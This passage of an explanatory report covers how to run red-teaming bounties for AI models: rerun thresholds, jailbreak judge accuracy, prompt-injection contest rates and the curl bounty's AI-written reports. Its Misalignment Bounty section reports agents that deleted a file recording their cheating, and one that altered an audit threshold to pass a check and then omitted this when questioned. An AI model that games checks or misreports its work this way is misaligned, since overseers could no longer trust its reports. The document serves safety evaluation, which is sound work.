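| Scope | 700 | 2 | 23 | 200 |
| Duplication | 500 | 3 | 25 | 200 |
| Reproduction | 300 | 5 | 25 | 180 |
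| Severity and decision | 120 | 60 | 120 | |

The whole review takes about 193 hours. If a pharmacist spent an hour on every submission, it would take 1,000.

The drawback is that mistakes accumulate from one layer to the next. If each of the four early checks wrongly removes 5% of the good reports that reach it, only 81% of them get to the pharmacist. The company can estimate this loss by having someone fully review a random sample of the rejected reports. If three out of 50 turn out to be good, then about 53 of the 880 rejected reports were probably good.

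This order should have two exceptions. First, staff should immediately send a pharmacist any report that might describe an immediate danger. They can't rely on contributors to identify these reports, because contributors gain by calling everything critical. Second, staff shouldn't close a report as a duplicate of one they rejected for insufficient evidence, because the later report may contain the missing evidence.

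### Rerunning an attack

Staff can fail to reproduce a true report. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100), but staff who rerun it five times have a 95% chance of seeing it fail every time.

Many organisers would therefore set a threshold, such as at least three successes in five reruns. An attack that works half the time passes this test half the time, and one that works 10% of the time passes in fewer than one case in 100. The rule keeps out weak attacks, but the result for an attack close to the threshold is almost down to chance. Requiring at least eight successes in twenty reruns separates these two attacks better.

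| True success rate | Passes 3 of 5 | Passes 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 94% | Almost 100% |

Staff don't need to do all 20 reruns for every attack. If they stop whenever the first five all fail, they drop 59% of the attacks that work 10% of the time but only 3% of those that work half the time.

The contributor's own transcript shouldn't count towards the pass mark, because the contributor chose it for having worked. Many attacks that had won in the contest failed when Dziemian and colleagues tried them once more on the same model. Staff also need to pool every rerun of the same attack, whoever submits it. Otherwise, if an attack works 10% of the time, someone who submits it 50 times under different names has about a 35% chance of passing the three-in-five rule at least once.

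A fixed threshold is a poor way to decide what the company should repair because a rare failure can still affect many users, as with the kettle refunds. For the most serious rules, the company could accept reports of rare failures and do more of the testing itself. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the company has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 reruns, which cost $15 at five cents each. The company also has to keep a working copy of each version of the bot, since being unable to reproduce a failure on a newer version doesn't show that the contributor was wrong.

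### How judges go wrong

Somebody or something has to decide whether each rerun succeeded. With hundreds of reruns per report, that is usually a program.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 model replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the judge flags. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models acting as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 real failures, the classifier caught about 97 and wrongly flagged about 19 other replies, while the language model with the lowest recall caught about six.

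The classifier was also open to attack. Gao used access to the classifier's internal workings to alter 30 failures it had confidently flagged, and it then passed 21 of them as safe. Bounty contributors want the opposite error, a harmless reply that the judge scores as a success, but they too have reason to study the judge as closely as the bot.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than chance. For replies to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model.

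These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But contributors to an open programme also discard refusals and submit what looks like a success, so the programme's judge also gets mostly hard cases.

Using several judges helped less than one might expect, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a contributor with 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which worked by generating a great many replies, had the lowest rate once the researchers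 corrected for false positives. The paper recommends asking for several flagged replies per target instead of stopping at the first, which fits well with the reproduction tests above.

Judge error can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected measured rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

where *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on both models succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet it reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other. Those numbers follow if the judge has a *TPR* of 0.76 and an *FPR* of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. An organiser should therefore check its judge against people separately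 for each model.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on the health chatbot succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 1% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate is then about 1.4%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged attacks actually failed. A person would have to check every flagged attack before the company could publish the figure.

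Human judges agree well on some questions. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 replies to plainly harmful requests and reached 95% agreement. The figure for the best automated judge, GPT-4, was 88%, though GPT-4 is now an old model. Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 agreed far less, but they worked without a definition of harm.

Some disagreement comes from the definition of a harmful reply. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Another organiser could reasonably count only workable instructions and report a lower rate for the same transcripts. The choice of requests raises a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly forbidden requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged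 that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

The chatbot's owner can reduce these disputes by asking reviewers two separate questions: whether the bot told the user to change a dose, and how much harm the answer could do. Reviewers who disagree on the first question should reread the transcript together. For the second, the owner should record every rating, not only the majority's.

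### The Misalignment Bounty

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a small programme that used most of these steps. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran it from 5 August to 9 September 2025 and asked the public for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users hadn't intended. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine (3%): one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250, for a total of $3,750.

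Contributors had to send a prompt, a description and a packaged environment, which was a sealed copy of the files and programs that the agent would use. With this package, staff could run the agent under the same conditions as the contributor. They ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, then used a language model to check the logs for signs of real misalignment. Finally, people analysed the examples and chose the winners.

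The top award went to an entry that used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The instructions required the agent to work out its moves by hand, without programming. It wrote a program anyway, the game detected this and created a file recording that the agent had cheated, and the agent tried to delete the file. In another winning entry, an agent had to audit some transactions and pass an automatic check. When the check failed because the audit had found too few suspicious payments, the agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and typed a new total into the report. When questioned later, it said it had completed the task and didn't mention either change.

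Staff judged submissions on eight criteria. Several concerned evidence or realism, such as whether the scenario was plausible and whether the misbehaviour arose without a contrived prompt. Others required an example to be easy to explain, show a threat that non-experts would understand and have "viral potential". These criteria suited a programme meant to raise public awareness, but they gave dull, common failures little chance of winning. The 3% award rate therefore reflects how compelling the judges found the entries and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

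Turtayev and colleagues also acknowledge that contributors could keep adjusting a scenario until it met the criteria, which is different from coming across misbehaviour in ordinary use. Staff didn't vary the winning prompts to see whether the behaviour survived small changes. By the standard the DEF CON judges applied in 2024, the nine winners are well-documented single failures. Palisade published the submissions so that others could test them further.

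The packaging made reports far easier to check, but it also limited who could take part. Most patients can't build the kind of sealed environment that a software engineer can build in an afternoon. The health chatbot's owner can get the same benefit by having contributors test the bot on its own website. The site would save the version, the settings and every reply, which would also stop anyone from inventing a transcript.

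### AI-written reports and the curl bounty

Invented evidence became a serious problem for bounties in 2025. Language models let people with little knowledge of a program produce "slop", long and confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. Maintainers had to work through each report to disprove it.

Daniel Stenberg, founder of the curl project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project's bug bounty had uncovered 81 real vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid out more than $90,000. But in the first half of 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI slop and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. By comparison, the security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions (19%) to its own public bounty since 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

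LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, and three or four admitted it before people stopped doing so. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. At the end of January 2026, the project closed the bounty and left HackerOne for another website. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the project soon decided leaving HackerOne had been a mistake and returned on 1 March, still without rewards.

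In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them were written with AI, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities. By June the project was getting more than one report a day, according to *Daniel's week June 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

When the maintainers received two reports a week and 5% were valid, they found one real vulnerability every ten weeks. At seven reports a week and 15% valid, they found about one a week, ten times as many. The small team's workload grew even though the reports were better, because it had more than three times as many to read and had to make a repair and publish a notice for each real vulnerability.

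Curl's figures can't separate the effect of removing the money from the effect of better AI tools, because the two changes came at almost the same time. Much better models, which could find real flaws, had appeared in February. The timing of other events gives some support to the idea that removing the money removed the slop. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which still paid, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.

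The project stopped taking vulnerability reports altogether in July 2026 to let its maintainers rest. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records one report sent to Stenberg's private address that month and no emergencies, though Stenberg concedes that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained anything. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Anyone can object to a rating, and the maintainers will reconsider if the argument is convincing. However, public reports also let attackers read about those flaws before they are fixed.

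In November, after asking to take part, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from an automated scanner run by Anthropic. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have created the weakness it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but most of those were not security problems. Many of the reports involved combinations of settings that no user was likely to try.

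In September, the same scanner had led to the discovery of one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. A programme that rejected every AI-written report would have rejected the report of that vulnerability too. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that Google adopted such a policy in March, and that HackerOne decided to stop taking submissions to a bounty for open-source software.

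Anyone running a red-teaming programme should expect the same sequence. Once the chatbot's website records every conversation, contributors can't submit invented failures, but they can have an AI produce thousands of real ones. Most would be rewordings of a few weaknesses, or replies that break a rule in a situation no patient will be in. The company's staff would then spend most of their time identifying duplicates and judging severity.

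### Identity checks, reputation and fees

Bounty platforms have responded mainly by controlling who may submit and how much. HackerOne had its busiest quarter on record in the third quarter of 2026, with 130% more reports than a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*). It now requires proof of identity before anyone can submit to a paid programme. Its AI agents close clear cases of spam, duplication and irrelevance, and handle nearly half of all reports. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simple decisions. A human reviews a closure if the submitter comments on it.

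In May 2026, Bugcrowd also introduced identity checks for its managed bounties. It limits how many reports people with poor records can have under review at once, and bans accounts that mass-produce submissions or send ten or more invalid ones. Both companies leave their unpaid reporting programmes open to people who haven't proved their identity.

The other controls depend on identity checks, because someone with 20 accounts can evade a ban or a limit. But a patient who wants to report what the health chatbot said about an HIV drug may not want to upload a passport first. The company could require identification only when it pays someone, and accept unpaid reports anonymously.

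Reputation scores are harder on newcomers. Node.js, a widely used programming tool, received more than 30 vulnerability reports in the month to 15 January 2026. Its security team could not handle that many, so it began requiring a minimum score on HackerOne, which rates people by the quality of their past reports. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* at first said newcomers could still send a limited number, but an update on 19 February withdrew this. People without a score must now contact the team through a chat group. If every programme did the same, nobody could earn a first score.

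The loss would be greater in red-teaming than in software security. A score earned by reporting website faults helps predict whether a contributor's next website report will be sound, but not whether a pharmacist has noticed a dangerous answer. The argument for an open call was that useful ideas may come from people with no record in the field.

A limit on the number of invalid reports can also penalize the people who contribute most. In 2026, about 16% of curl's reports described vulnerabilities, about 43% described ordinary bugs, and about 41% described neither. Someone with that record would reach ten invalid reports after about 24 submissions if only the last group counted as invalid, and after about 12 if ordinary bugs counted too. A limit on the *share* of invalid reports would be fairer to people who send many good ones.

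An entry fee, which seems to avoid judging people by their past, hardly distinguishes honest newcomers from people who submit slop. Suppose the company takes a $20 deposit with each report and returns it if the report is valid. An honest newcomer whose reports are valid 16% of the time loses $16.80 per report on average, and someone whose slop is valid 5% of the time loses $19. The newcomer is also more likely to be put off. Returning the deposit for any honest, complete report would solve this, but staff would then have to judge honesty.

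In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a public system for testing AI models that would combine several of these controls, including giving more weight to contributors with good records and penalising those who cheat. They point out that AI evaluations generally lack the identity checks and appeals that people expect in important exams. They have built only a prototype, so the bounty platforms offer better evidence of how such controls work in practice.

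Limits on open reports probably burden newcomers least. The chatbot's owner could let each new contributor have one report under review at a time and raise the limit after a valid one. This would slow down someone with 500 machine-written reports without affecting a patient who has a single bad answer to report. Contributors appeal only against rejections, as the 2025 agent contest showed, so the company should also recheck a random sample of the reports it accepted.

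### What a success rate measures

When the programme ends, the company will want to publish a number, usually the attack success rate. This rate depends on the bot, but also on who attacked it, how long they tried and how the organiser counted.

Suppose the company tests two versions of its chatbot. Beginners make 1,000 attempts on version A, and 40 succeed. On version B, beginners make 750 attempts and succeed 15 times, while experienced attackers make 250 attempts and succeed 25 times. Attacks succeed 4% of the time against both versions, but beginners succeed only 2% of the time against B. Version B looks no better overall because some of its attackers were experienced, and nobody knows how A would do against them.

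The company could avoid this by assigning contributors to versions at random, or by comparing the versions separately for each group. Dziemian and colleagues did something close to random assignment in the 2026 prompt-injection contest. They gave the models random false names for each contributor and listed them alphabetically by those names, so the order differed from person to person. Contributors could still switch between models, and they made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. This makes the ranking of the models more credible than the success rates.

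The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply didn't reveal it, which lowered those rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are about 2% and 0.5%. Attacks on Gemini therefore succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude by the published measure, but about eight times as often if only harmful actions are counted.

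Counting by goal instead of by attempt can also distort comparisons between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but sampled 392 replies per prompt for the first and one for the second. They compare this to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and an old one by its three-year rate.

Large totals can give a false sense of precision. For agents that use tools, the 2026 contest's success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96%. The interval accounts for chance variation across tens of thousands of attempts, but not for variation in which skilled people enter. Since a small group made most of the attempts, another contest with the same rules could easily produce a rate well outside that interval.

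A contest also differs from real use. Contributors in 2026 could see the whole conversation they were inserting text into, which a real attacker usually can't, but they had only one turn to influence the agent. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and some contests switch off the filters that surround a model in a finished product. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in actual use. For the chatbot's owner, it is most useful to compare versions of its own bot, with the same filters, rules, judge and mix of contributors each time.

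### When nobody succeeds

Suppose 300 attempts on the dosing rule all fail. If the attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. Under the statistical "rule of three", the true success rate after *n* failures and no successes could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. So 300 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 1%, and the company would need about 30,000 straight failures to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

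A target can go unbroken by chance. Contributors failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios of the 2026 contest. If they had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the average for this model, a scenario would stay unbroken about 20% of the time. Twenty-four unbroken scenarios are more than chance alone would explain, so some were probably harder than average, but nobody can tell which.

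The rule of three also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. If one person in 100 has the knowledge to break the dosing rule, a programme with 100 contributors has a 37% chance of including nobody who can, and more attempts by the same people wouldn't help. The rule of three doesn't allow for a judge that misses real failures either, as Gao's language models often did.

The company can check how far to trust a clean result by planting weaknesses of varying difficulty, perhaps ten, in the test copy of its bot without telling anyone. If contributors find nine of them and nothing else, that is fairly reassuring, at least about flaws of the kinds it planted. If they find only three, the company has learned that its programme misses most weaknesses.
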